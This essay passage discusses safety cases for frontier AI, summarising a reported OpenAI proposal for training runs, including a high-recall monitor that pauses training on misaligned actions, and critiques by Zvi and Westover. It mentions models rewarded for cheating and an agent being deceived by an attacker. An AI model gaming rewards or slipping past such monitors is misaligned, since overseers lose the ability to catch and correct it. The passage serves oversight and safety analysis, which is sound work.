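Some developers and researchers want to adopt the safety case, used in aviation and nuclear power, for the most advanced AI models, often called frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that explains, with evidence, why a system is safe enough to use in particular conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about using them for frontier AI as just beginning.

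OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines ask developers to avoid rewarding models for cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and get approval from senior staff, including the head of safety.

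One of the guidelines describes a monitor that closely resembles a protective relay. It would check for misaligned actions, alert a person on call and automatically pause the training run. OpenAI prefers false alarms to missed incidents, so it wants the monitor to have high recall. A false pause wastes computing time but probably harms nobody outside the company, which makes pausing a much safer default than disconnecting a power line. But if the monitor is a language model, its developers still have to show that it detects the actions that matter.

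The September guidelines cover only training, so a company can't use them to decide whether a finished agent may isolate computers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, although its board's safety committee may oversee them.

Thezvi considers the proposal a large improvement on current practice but doubts that it would be a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This is a good suggestion because the safeguard may not work the next time, which is also why engineers look for hidden failures.

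Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. He argues that commercial pressure would then lead auditors to approve weak arguments, and companies would continue as before with the auditors' endorsement. Britain's AI Security Institute also finds, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that recent progress has outpaced several risk management practices.

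Westover's objection is strong for a model with broad access, because the argument for safety depends on how the model will behave. It is much weaker for the agent that isolates laptops, because engineers can assume that the model will sometimes be wrong, or that an attacker will deceive it, and still show that it can't isolate more than 20 laptops an hour.
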